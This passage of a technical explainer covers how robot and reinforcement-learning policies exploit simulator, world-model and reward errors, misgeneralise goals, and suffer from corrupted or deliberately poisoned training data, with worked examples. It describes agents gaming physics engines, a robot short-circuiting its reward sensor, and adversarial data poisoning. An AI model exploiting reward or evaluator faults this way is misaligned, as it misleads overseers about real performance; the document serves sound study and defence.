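v = √(2 × 0.8 × 9.81 × 2) = 5.60 m/s

On the real floor, with μ = 0.5, a robot braking from this speed needs

5.60² / (2 × 0.5 × 9.81) = 3.2 m

and goes over the ledge. Its simulated score is 5.60 and its real score is zero. The best speed on the real floor is 4.43 m/s.

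The wrong friction makes no difference to the score at speeds up to 4.43 m/s, because the robot stops in time both in the simulator and on the real floor. It matters only between 4.43 and 5.60 m/s, where the robot stops in time only in the simulator. An engineer who picked a speed at random between 0 and 5.60 m/s would have a 79% chance of a safe stop on the real floor. Training always ends at the top of the dangerous range, because the score keeps rising with speed until the simulated robot can barely stop in time.

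A much smaller error would have the same result. With a simulated friction of 0.51, the best speed is 4.47 m/s, and the real robot needs 2.04 m to stop. This 2% error reduces the score to zero because the best speed leaves no margin for stopping. An equal error in the other direction does little harm. With a simulated friction of 0.49, the robot drives at 4.38 m/s and loses 1% of the best possible score. If the engineer picks one of these two simulators at random for training, the simulated friction is right on average, but the robot's average score on the real floor is only 2.2, compared with about 4.4 in training.

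Something similar happened in *PGDG* (2026), where policies trained on simulated data controlled a real two-armed robot handling a cardboard object. Their most common failure was that the object slipped unexpectedly. The simulator treated the cardboard as rigid, but the real cardboard deformed at the points of contact, which lowered its effective friction. Slips were a particular problem during fast movements. *PGDG* doesn't test whether training had favoured fast movements because of the friction error.

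### Exploiting faults in physics engines

Besides exploiting wrong parameters, some policies exploit simulated behaviour that no real object could show. In a 2020 study, Baker and colleagues trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek against each other. The agents learned to exploit the physics engine, the part of the simulator that calculates motion and contact, and gained an advantage that the researchers hadn't expected, according to a review by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues. This did no harm because the study took place entirely in simulation, but a robot trained in the same way would have learned moves that it could not perform. In another case, navigation agents learned to move by sliding along simulated walls.

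Contact remains a weak point of simulators. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) presents SIMUGUARD, a tool for finding contacts that a physics engine registers between objects whose shapes don't touch. Such contacts can change a policy's benchmark score even if the policy never learned to exploit them.

The training method in *ConCent* (2026) is designed to guard against false contacts. It uses one real demonstration to work out which contacts occur and in what order, then trains the policy to reproduce that sequence. The policy can no longer raise its score through contacts that never happen in reality, but it also has less freedom to find a better way of doing the task than the demonstrator's.

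### Exploiting world models

A world model can be exploited in more ways, because its predictions can be wrong in any way where it lacks data. A policy can exploit these errors while training in the model, as can a planner that uses the model to choose actions. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) examines planners that repeatedly adjust a sequence of actions to improve its predicted result. Nothing keeps the actions close to those in the training data, so the planner can push the model into states that are rare or absent in that data. The model's errors are large in those states and accumulate as it predicts further ahead.

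The clearest measurements come from *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026). In its Wall task, a simulated agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, samples new sequences around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. The researchers carried out the plan reached after each round on 148 problems. The plans succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% when the search ran for 60, even though the predicted results kept improving.

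They also checked how well the model ranked plans. At round 10, 85% of a predicted difference between two plans carried over to the real outcome. By round 20, this had fallen to 44%. By then the search had found most of the real improvements and was choosing plans largely because of the model's errors.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures to biased data. In the published recordings for this task, the images show the agent moving twice as far per action as the stored positions do. The model learned both rates and predicted that each action would change the agent's position by half the true amount, yet its error on held-out data looked normal. The failing plans used actions that were too large. When the researchers trained the model further on corrected positions, the success rate rose from 39% to 82%.

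They also improved the planner without correcting the model. A small network estimates which actions would produce the predicted states, and the planner penalises plans whose actions don't match. This raised success to 76%, compared with 52% when each action was instead limited to the range in the training data. The limit didn't help on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Few actions had left that range, and the planner could still combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model got wrong.

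Exploitation varied widely across the 13 combinations of world model, task and planner that the researchers tested. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

Feedback again reduced failures. The usual procedure for the Wall task stops each search after 10 rounds and lets the agent plan again from wherever it ends up. The first plan solved 54% of the problems, and a second raised the total to 88%. All these tests took place in simulators, where a bad first plan does no physical harm. A real robot that drops a glass or drives off a ledge can't undo the damage by planning again.

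A planner cannot correct a model's errors about contact by searching more. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a planner trained through a world model of an arm and a cube. When the gripper missed the cube, the model sometimes predicted that the cube would stick to the arm anyway. The researchers ran the planner, added its failures to the model's training data and retrained both. On the harder problems, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with one world model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another. The paper does not settle when the planner might start exploiting the model's errors again.

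Policies trained inside world models can go wrong in the same way. *HaWMPO* (2026) cites WoVR, an earlier system whose developers found that the world model's false predictions had misdirected the training of robot policies. Singh reports that a walking policy trained in the published model of ANYmal D earned an imagined return of 2.07 and fell in 10% of its test episodes. Policies trained in three models that Singh had rebuilt from the published recordings earned higher imagined returns, of 3.79, 3.95 and 5.13, but fell in all 80 of their test episodes.

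The recordings contained 10,000 steps of walking and no falls, so the rebuilt models had no examples of falling to learn from. They predicted a fall in at most 0.2% of imagined episodes. The policies also strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as the original developers' policy did, into states where nothing in the data could correct the models' predictions. These results come from one independent researcher, who tested the policies in a physics simulator he had built himself, not on a real robot.

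In a later experiment, Singh trained the published model further on data from his physics simulator and tested 18 versions. All 18 predicted walking more accurately than the original, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them failed to walk. He had measured accuracy along the path of a policy that already walked well, whereas a policy in training also passes through states where it stumbles.

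## Checking the training data for missing cases and false cues

The ANYmal D recordings that Singh used were accurate, but they contained no falls, and every policy trained in the world models he fitted to them fell over. True records can still misrepresent the world. They may leave out situations that the deployed agent will meet, or contain a coincidence that ends at deployment, such as a camera angle that always went with the same task. (Altered or wrong records call for different checks.)

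### Actions nobody tried

To improve on the decision-maker behind the logged data, an algorithm has to compare the recorded actions with others, and it must guess what those others would have earned. Many offline reinforcement learning methods estimate Q(s, a), the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. For each recorded step, they move the estimate towards

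r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over all the actions a′ available there, whether or not anyone tried them. If the network overestimates an untried action, the maximum tends to select it. The search for the best simulated score has the same weakness, but here the guesses are worst where records are missing, and the errors spread backwards. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 10 in state s′ adds 9.9 to the target for the step before it. Since an offline agent can't try the overrated action, the estimate stays wrong.

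The usual reply is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty from each estimate that grows as the relevant records become scarcer. Suppose a delivery robot can take three routes, and the score of a single run has a standard deviation of 2. The penalty here is two standard errors:

| Route | Recorded runs | Average score | Penalty | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 5.0 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
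| B | 25 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| C | 1 | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

Without the penalty, the robot would take route C on the strength of a single run. With it, the robot takes route A.

A short argument shows what pessimism buys. Write Q̂(a) for the estimate and b(a) for the penalty, and assume that no estimate is off by more than its penalty. If â is the action with the highest score after the penalty, then for any other action a

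Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − b(â) ≥ Q̂(a) − b(a) ≥ Q(a) − 2b(a)

So the chosen action is at most 2b(a) worse than a. This bound depends only on how well the records cover action a, so they need to cover one good way of acting and can omit the bad ones. Without the penalty, the same steps give a bound of b(a) + b(â), and â is often the action with the fewest records.

The drawback is that the robot stays close to what its predecessors did. Route B may be better than A, but the robot will never take it and so will never gather evidence for it. The braking robot's cautious operator never drove above 2 m/s, so a policy pessimistic enough to stay within those records scores about 2 on a floor where the best score is 4.43.

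The size of the penalty is also hard to set. A neural network provides no simple count of relevant records, so engineers may train several networks on the same data and base the penalty on how much their predictions differ, although the networks can all make the same wrong prediction. A penalty also doesn't help if the records omit a cause. Suppose an operator drove fast only when the floor was dry, and nobody logged the state of the floor. The records would contain many safe fast runs, so the penalty for driving fast would be small and the policy would drive fast on a wet floor.

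### Why imitation drifts

Imitation learning avoids estimating the value of actions. In its simplest form, behavioural cloning, a network learns to predict what an expert did in each recorded situation. Its error rate on held-out expert records can be very low, but that rate applies only in states the expert visits, and the network's mistakes lead it into other states.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how much this can cost. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the probability that the learner departs from the expert's action at step t, in the states the expert visits, and let ε be the average of these probabilities. The learner's first mistake comes at step t with probability at most εₜ, because until then it has followed the expert exactly. After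 that mistake it may be somewhere the expert never went, where nothing limits its errors. In the worst case it pays the full cost of every remaining step, which is at most T. Adding up over all the steps gives

extra cost ≤ T(ε₁ + ε₂ + … ) = T × εT = εT²

a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, it comes to 100, the cost of failing at every step. If a mistake is equally likely at each step and nothing can put it right, the expected cost is about 37.

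Now suppose that the learner's error rate is 0.01 in the states it visits itself, and that an expert who took over after a mistake could keep the extra cost of that mistake down to u. Compare a run in which the learner controls the first t steps and the expert the rest with a run in which the learner controls one step more. The two differ by one action, which is wrong with probability εₜ and then costs at most u. Extending the learner's control one step at a time until it covers the whole task gives

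extra cost ≤ uεT

The bound is 1 when u = 1, and 10 if recovering from a mistake takes ten steps at full cost. But if nobody can recover from a mistake, u may be as large as T, and the bound is again εT².

A low error rate in the learner's own states requires training data from those states. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, collects them as follows:

1. Record the expert doing the task and train a policy on the records.
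2. Run that policy and save the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that does best on validation.

The expert may take some of the actions in the early rounds, so that a poor policy does not fill the dataset with states a better one would never enter. Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds at least one of the policies satisfies the bound uεT plus a constant, where ε is the error of the single policy that best fits all the collected data. The guarantee is therefore weak if no available policy fits the data well.

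One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off. Training on more laps by a human expert didn't reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling after 15 rounds of one lap each. In a version of Super Mario Bros., a player trained only to copy the expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its records contained no examples of getting free. DAgger's policies eventually learned to get free because the early policies got stuck and the expert labelled those moments.

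The method needs an expert who can answer thousands of such questions, and it puts an unfinished policy in control of the machine. A fall does no harm in a game, but with a car or a heavy robot, step 2 needs a simulator or someone ready to intervene.

### Reading the brake light

A cloned policy can also fail because it has learned to rely on the wrong part of its input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. The network may learn to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

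Ordinary validation would miss this. Suppose the records contain 10,000 frames, the expert brakes 20 times for 50 frames each, and the light in each frame reflects the action in the frame before. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only in the first frame of each braking and the first frame after it. That makes 40 errors, so the rule is 99.6% accurate, on held-out records as well as in training. But on the road, a car that follows the rule never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after braking. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause, since it makes the expert brake and so turns on the light.

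The brake light is an illustration. In their experiments, de Haan and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts in two simple control tasks and three Atari games. Some networks also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number in a corner of the screen. All the networks had almost no error on held-out expert data, but those with the extra input needed far more demonstrations to perform as well in play as the others, or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the validation error and the score in play.

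The same pattern appears in results that Wang and colleagues published for a driving network in the video game GTA V. When the network also received the car's past positions, it predicted the expert's actions better, but it drove an average of 145 units of distance instead of 269 and had 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, because a policy that can infer the last action from its history may simply repeat it.

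De Haan and colleagues propose to find the false cue by intervention. They train one network with random subsets of its inputs masked, so that it contains a policy for every choice of inputs. Then they run these policies in the environment and fit a linear regression to their returns to learn which inputs raise the return and which lower it. In the two control tasks, this identified the right inputs after tens of episodes. They also tested a variant in which they ask an expert about states where the policies disagree. It needed far fewer expert answers than DAgger in the control tasks but did not work on the Atari games.

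The method assumes that each input variable stands for one thing. When the researchers mixed the variables in one control task, the method performed worse. For camera images, a separate network must first split the image into such variables, and that step lowered scores in the games. The method also requires trials or an expert to question, because if the light and the braking always occur together in the records, there is no way to tell from the records which causes the other. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, correctly predicting the expert's actions after interventions requires the right causal graph.

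### False cues in robot foundation models

False cues also affect vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot actions. Most learn by imitating large collections of demonstrations. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined one such collection, Open X-Embodiment, which has more than a million episodes. When told in a simulator to put a spoon on a towel, three models trained on it picked up a Coke can instead. Both tasks were in the training data, but in different sub-datasets.

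The researchers explain this by how the collection came about. Teams recorded the sub-datasets separately, each with few scenes and viewpoints and little overlap with the others, so the look of the scene reveals which tasks to expect. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, they measure the link between task and viewpoint by

4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety (entropy, in bits) of tasks and of viewpoints within each sub-dataset. With one task and one viewpoint in each, C is 0 and the link is 1, its maximum. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 and the link falls to a third.

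This measure can mislead because it divides the information that task and viewpoint share by their total variety. The shared information is one bit in both cases, since the viewpoint still identifies which half of the data a recording came from. More variety within separate sub-datasets gives the network more to memorise before it can use the cue, but only overlap between the sub-datasets makes the cue less reliable.

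An experiment on a real robot arm supports collecting overlapping data. Xing and colleagues trained π₀, a VLA already pretrained on large robot datasets, on one object filmed from one viewpoint and another object filmed from a second. When they swapped the viewpoints, the model succeeded in 20% of trials and often did the task it had been trained on from that viewpoint. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints. Success rose to 75% and the wrong-task behaviour disappeared, although the first two objects still had one viewpoint each in the training data. Adding synthetic images of each scene from the other viewpoint raised success only to 55%. In a simulated test with a smaller VLA, increasing the number of viewpoints from 2 to 10 without any overlap between tasks reduced success under swapped viewpoints to zero.

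Whether a model learns a false cue depends on the model as well as the data. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, trained several VLAs on the same two simulated tasks, each with its own viewpoint, and then swapped the viewpoints. SmolVLA never followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction, although it is much smaller than π₀. When they replaced SmolVLA's vision-language component with one that scores higher on general benchmarks, the resulting model often followed the viewpoint. A developer therefore can't rule out false cues in a dataset by testing one model on it, or rely on general benchmark scores to choose a model.

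Their paper also offers a check that needs no robot runs. Feed the model a recorded image from task B with the instruction for task A. Then compare the internal state from which it computes its action with the average states for the two ordinary pairings:

m = (distance to the state for task A − distance to the state for task B) / (distance between the two)

A positive m means the model is following the image. Across 21 combinations of model and viewpoint difference, m had a rank correlation of 0.83 with the rate of wrong-task behaviour. The engineer still has to suspect the right cue beforehand, and these tests involved only one kind of cue.

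*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how much varied data can do alone. The method trains an encoder on the same movements under altered viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds, and the policy learns to predict what the encoder retains across these changes. In a swapped-viewpoint test, success rose from zero to 58%, and the score for doing the wrong task fell from 0.73 to 0.05. On a wider set of visual disturbances, the method averaged 69.1%, compared with 38.2% for a policy with the same architecture and altered data but without the special training objective. A rival model did better under ordinary conditions (95.3% against 81.6%) and with changed backgrounds (93.6% against 70.0%), but it fell to 10.4% when the camera moved, compared with 68.4% for the new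 method.

### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning can produce a similar failure even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left and must pass obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agents still avoided the hazards and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin.

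They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains competent in the new setting but acts as if it had a different goal. When an agent loses its skills instead, the failure is easy to see because the agent gets stuck or dies. In the original levels, reaching the coin and going right earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured reaching the coin. The researchers made the end wall passable to check which rule fitted the agent's behaviour, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases.

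When researchers placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the test levels. More random placement reduced the misses further. The levels with a randomly placed coin are the only ones in which running to the end can fail to earn the reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was also enough to reduce the misses.

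Some false goals are harder to remove. In a maze game with cheese always in the top right corner, the agent learned to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a growing region around the corner, and the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large. Another game rewarded opening chests, which requires keys. After training with twice as many chests as keys, the agent collected every key in levels where keys were plentiful, including keys it didn't need.

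A success rate can hide an agent's reliance on a false cue. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level still collected it in 59% of test levels where the coin was placed at random. An agent picks up a coin by accident when it lies on the way, so Langosco and colleagues worked out how often an agent would run into an invisible coin and used that rate as the baseline.

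### Blind spots in the state description

In all these cases the agent had the information it needed, but a simulator may leave that information out. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) describes a driving simulator without emergency vehicles. To an agent trained there, the road looks the same whether or not an ambulance is behind the car, so the agent keeps driving. Further training in that simulator would not help, because the two situations call for different actions and the agent cannot tell them apart.

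"Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning" defines a blind spot as a simulator state in which the agent's action is unacceptable in at least one of the real situations that look like that state. One unacceptable action is therefore enough to prove that a state is a blind spot, but an observer who sees only acceptable actions, however many, can't rule it out. If the agent's action is unacceptable in 5% of the real situations that look like a state, an observer who watches 20 of them at random has a 36% chance of seeing no unacceptable actions.

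Their method collects judgements of the agent's actions and trains a classifier to predict which states are blind spots, so that the agent can ask for help there. It relies on blind spots correlating with something the agent can observe. For example, an agent that can't recognise an ambulance may still detect a large vehicle.

The kind of feedback made a large difference when the expert was lenient. In a modified version of Flappy Bird, with a simulated expert who objected only to serious errors, an agent that never asked for help scored −316 and one that always asked scored 13. An agent trained on corrections to its own behaviour scored −125 and asked 14% of the time. One trained on expert demonstrations, with a later review of the points where it would have acted differently, scored −373, worse than never asking. The expert had avoided the dangerous states, so the demonstrations did not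 cover them. With a strict expert, who accepted only the best action, the kinds of feedback gave similar results. Even the best of these agents scored far below the one that always asked, and the tests involved only two simple games.

### A checklist for the records

Counting comes first because it needs no robot time. Most of the interventions can run in a simulator if it can reproduce the suspected cue.

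| What to do | Finding | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Count records by state and action along the path of the new policy | Some cells are empty or nearly so | The estimated return there is a guess. Collect data, or keep the policy to covered actions |
| Count records that begin off course and end in recovery | There are few or none | Imitation will drift. Run the learner under supervision and have the expert label its states |
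| Cross-tabulate tasks with viewpoint, site, operator and lighting | Each task has its own setting | Held-out scores can't reveal a false cue. Record some tasks in several settings |
| Swap the settings of two tasks | The policy does the task that belongs to the setting | It follows the setting. Add overlapping data or change the training method, then repeat the swap |
| Mask one input at a time, starting with past actions | Held-out error rises but performance in use improves | The input is a false cue. Remove it, or train on states where it misleads |
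| Move the goal away from its usual place | The agent goes competently to the old place | The reward never separated the two goals. Vary the goal's position in training and test again |
| Log a supervisor's corrections | The same observation needs different actions at different times | The agent lacks a sensor or a memory. Supply it, or make the agent stop and ask |

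## Finding and withstanding corrupted training data

Checks for coverage and false cues don't test whether each record is correct, and some records are wrong. A joint sensor can freeze and report the same angle while the arm moves. An operator can mark a dropped object as a successful grasp, or a bug can assign an undeserved reward. If two clocks are out of sync, the log pairs an action with an image from a different moment. Someone may also alter records on purpose to make the trained policy misbehave, which security researchers call poisoning.

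How a fault spreads through the data matters. A labelling slip affects one record, a frozen sensor affects a run of consecutive records, and a wrong clock setting affects everything the machine logged. An attacker can pick the records where a change does the most harm.

### Clock offsets

Clock offsets are easy to miss because each reading is correct. If a hand moves at 0.5 m/s and the log stamps its camera images 50 ms late, each image shows the hand 2.5 cm behind the position stored with it. Pairing an action with an image taken afterwards can do more damage, because the image already shows the action's effect and gives the network a false cue, like the brake light.

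*DexUMI* (2025), a system that records human hand movements to train robot hands, subtracts each sensor's delay from the time its reading arrived. To find the delay of the finger sensors, the researchers replay a recording on the robot hand and overlay the two sets of images. The robot's fingers run ahead of the recorded ones if the estimate is too large and lag behind if it is too small.

*Pixel* (2026) describes a robot system that stores two times for every reading, one from the source and one from its arrival, so engineers can measure the delay. For each training step, the system uses the latest reading at or before that moment, and it does the same in deployment. *FOMI* (2026) instead uses the nearest reading, which may come slightly after the step (up to 5 ms for its camera, which takes 100 images a second). Its developers flag gaps of more than 20 ms between images as lost frames and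 plot the time differences between sensors.

A policy can also learn to allow for delays. *Chronos Policy* (2026) gives the policy the times at which the sensors captured its observations and at which its actions will run. The paper reports better tolerance of timing mismatches, in simulation and on real robots, with no loss under normal timing, though the method still needs accurate timestamps.

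### How five bad records change a choice

Suppose action A truly returns 10 and action B 11, and the log holds 100 records of each. A fault makes five of A's records read 100. A's mean is then

(95 × 10 + 5 × 100) / 100 = 14.5

and an agent that compares means prefers A. Two such records would have been enough, since each one raises the mean by 0.9. A's median stays at 10, and it would not move until half of A's records were wrong.

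Like the overestimate of an untried action, this error spreads backwards through bootstrapping (building each state's estimate from the next one's), so it reaches states that don't appear in the faulty records. If A and B are the choices in state s, the agent values s at 14.5 instead of 11. Ten steps earlier, with γ = 0.99 and no rewards on the way, the overestimate is still 3.2. If the agent can choose there between s and an equally distant state worth 12, it will head for s. An engineer who inspects only the records from that junction will find nothing wrong, because they are all correct.

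If A really does return 100 one time in twenty, its true average is 14.5 and the agent should choose it, but an agent that compares medians can miss this. The log contains the same numbers whether the 100s are faults or rare successes, so nobody can tell which they are from the returns alone.

### What theory permits

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked how well any algorithm can do if an adversary may inspect the log and replace a share ε of its records with anything. They study problems in which d features describe each state and action, and an episode lasts H steps. Whatever algorithm the engineer uses, the loss in the worst case is at least of the order of

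dHε

In a problem without further structure, d is the number of state-action pairs. If there are 100 pairs, at least one accounts for no more than 1% of the records. An adversary who can alter 0.1% of the log can therefore change a tenth of that pair's records, which can shift its average reward by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If another action's average lies halfway between the true value and the altered one, the learner cannot tell which action is better, and it must lose at least 0.05 per step either when the log is clean or when it is corrupted. An adversary who can alter 1% of the log can change every record of the pair. Collecting more data does not help if the corrupted share stays the same.

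Their algorithm, robust least-squares value iteration, works backwards from the last step of the episode. At each step it estimates the reward plus the value of the next state, using regression that tolerates some false records, and then picks the action with the highest estimate. Its guarantee depends on how well the records cover the features. If they cover all the features, the loss that remains with unlimited data is proportional to ε/ξ, where ξ measures how well the records cover the worst-covered feature. The algorithm does not need to know ε in this case, but the bound is useful only if ε is smaller than ξ, because otherwise the adversary could replace all the evidence about that feature.

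If the records cover only some policies, the algorithm also subtracts a pessimism penalty, and it can then perform about as well as any policy the records cover. Its loss now grows with √ε, which is 0.1 when 1% of the records are false. Setting the penalty also requires knowing ε or a close upper limit.

Zhang and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs information about how much of the data may be corrupted. For example, suppose a log holds 9,800 records of action B, which succeeded half the time, and 200 of action A, which succeeded 150 times. If the log is clean, A succeeds 75% of the time. But an adversary who can alter 1% of the log could have turned 100 of A's failures into successes, in which case A really succeeds 25% of the time. A learner that reliably finds the best action in clean data must choose A, so if the log is corrupted in this way, it succeeds 25 percentage points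 less often than it would with B. A learner given the 1% limit can choose B, whose recorded success rate the adversary can shift by only about one percentage point. If the log is clean, though, this learner succeeds 25 percentage points less often than it would with A.

Later theoretical results still depend on coverage. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) allows more flexible value estimates but assumes that the records cover one good policy and that the learner knows the total corruption. For learners that first fit a model of the environment, *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) gives a loss that grows with corruption divided by coverage. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same kind of adversary for several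 agents and also requires coverage.

### When the reward reading is wrong

A faulty reward sensor can give the same false reading every time the agent enters a certain state. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give the example of a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and earns it the maximum reward. More experience doesn't expose the fault, because the robot reads the shower's reward only while standing in the shower. (Human ratings of a language model's answers can be consistently wrong as well.)

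They prove that an agent with only these readings cannot in general recover the true reward. Take any world in which true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some fault turns them into the readings the agent sees. In a mirror world, a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, and a different fault produces the same readings. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds. If it earns 80 over 100 steps in one, it earns 20 in the other. The robot cannot tell whether its shower reading is false, or whether showers are valuable and its readings for baking cakes are false. If every fault is possible, any policy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst policy.

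Treating the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward doesn't help an agent much. Everitt and colleagues construct cases in which such an agent suffers nearly the largest possible loss, even though the observed reward is false in at most two states and good states are plentiful.

Learning about a state's reward from other states does help. For example, a supervisor in the laboratory can judge a description of the robot in the shower. Suppose readings are false in at most q of the states from which the agent can observe. The agent can then recover a state's true reward by observing it from one state known to be safe, or by taking a majority vote over observations from more than 2q states. If two states give false readings, five are enough. This assumes that the fault depends on where the agent is when it gets the information, so the method won't correct a supervisor who misjudges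 showers and gives the same wrong answer everywhere.

An agent that can't tell which rewards are corrupt can limit the damage by optimising less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles, with one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and goal tiles worth 0.9. With four goal tiles, an ordinary Q-learning agent had an average observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.01. The best quantilising agent had the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77. The method relies on good options outnumbering corrupt ones, so with a single goal tile the agent picked the corrupt tile more often, and the best true reward fell to 0.38.

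### Tests on corrupted datasets

*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) compares how well seven algorithms learn from deliberately corrupted data from three simulated robots, Halfcheetah, Walker2d and Hopper. In each test, the researchers picked 30% of the records at random and changed the state, the action, the reward or the next state. They shifted states, actions and next states by up to one standard deviation in each dimension, and replaced rewards with random numbers between −30 and 30 because smaller reward errors had done little harm. In an adversarial version, they used a trained value network to find the most damaging changes to states, actions and next states within the same limits, and they reversed the sign of rewards.

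They then ran the policies in the undamaged simulators, with four training runs per setting. On their scale, a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100. These are averages over the three robots:

| Method | States | Actions | Rewards | Next states | All random | All adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 20.5 |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 21.7 |
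| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 13.7 |
| CQL | 23.7 | 50.8 | 57.6 | 9.9 | 35.5 | 26.6 |
| SQL | 3.3 | 64.1 | 42.6 | 25.0 | 33.8 | 25.8 |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| RIQL | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 56.2 |

Behavioural cloning lost only 0.4% of its clean-data score under random corruption, but that score was already low. EDAC and MSG train several value networks and use a pessimistic estimate from them. EDAC had the highest score when actions were corrupted and almost the lowest when states were corrupted, so a developer who tested it on only one type of fault could badly misjudge it.

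IQL (implicit Q-learning) also estimates values, but its policy learns by imitating recorded actions, giving more weight to those that seem better. A wrong value can therefore give a recorded action too much weight, but it doesn't lead the policy to untried actions that the value network overrates. When Yang and colleagues replaced imitation with a direct search for high values, the score fell to almost zero. But imitation can't be the whole explanation, because SQL, which they also class as a weighted imitation method, scored 3.3 with corrupted states.

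RIQL is their own modification of IQL. It rescales the observations and replaces the squared error in value learning with the Huber loss, which for an error x is

x² / (2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

With the squared error, a record that is off by 90 pulls on the estimate 90 times as hard as one that is off by 1, whereas with the Huber loss and δ = 1, both pull equally hard. For the 100 records of action A, the Huber loss gives an estimate of 10.05 instead of 14.5, so the agent correctly chooses B. The gain from the Huber loss was largest for corrupted next states. A false next state makes the algorithm bootstrap from the value of the wrong state, which produces a few extreme targets.

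RIQL also trains three or five value networks and uses one of the lower estimates. The estimates differ more for corrupted records, so using a low one reduces those records' influence. IQL takes the lower of two estimates, which can reduce values without limit when next states are wrong.

The comparison favours RIQL somewhat, because Yang and colleagues chose its settings separately for each robot and type of corruption, which an engineer who doesn't know what is wrong with the data can't do. Yang and colleagues also prove that the harm to IQL vanishes as the dataset grows, provided total corruption grows more slowly than the data. That condition fails when 30% of the records are always wrong. They damaged records chosen at random, whereas a frozen sensor or a clock offset damages neighbouring records in the same way, so the scores are weak evidence about such faults.

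Neighbouring records can help when the errors are independent. A Decision Transformer, which predicts actions from a stretch of the trajectory, averaged 51.1 in the same tests with corrupted states, compared with 39.4 for RIQL, although it did worse overall. *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling* (2024) pursues this approach. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* (2024) uses uncertainty estimates instead, and its tests include corruption of all four parts at once. When all four parts are corrupted independently, each in 30% of records, 76% of records contain at least one error.

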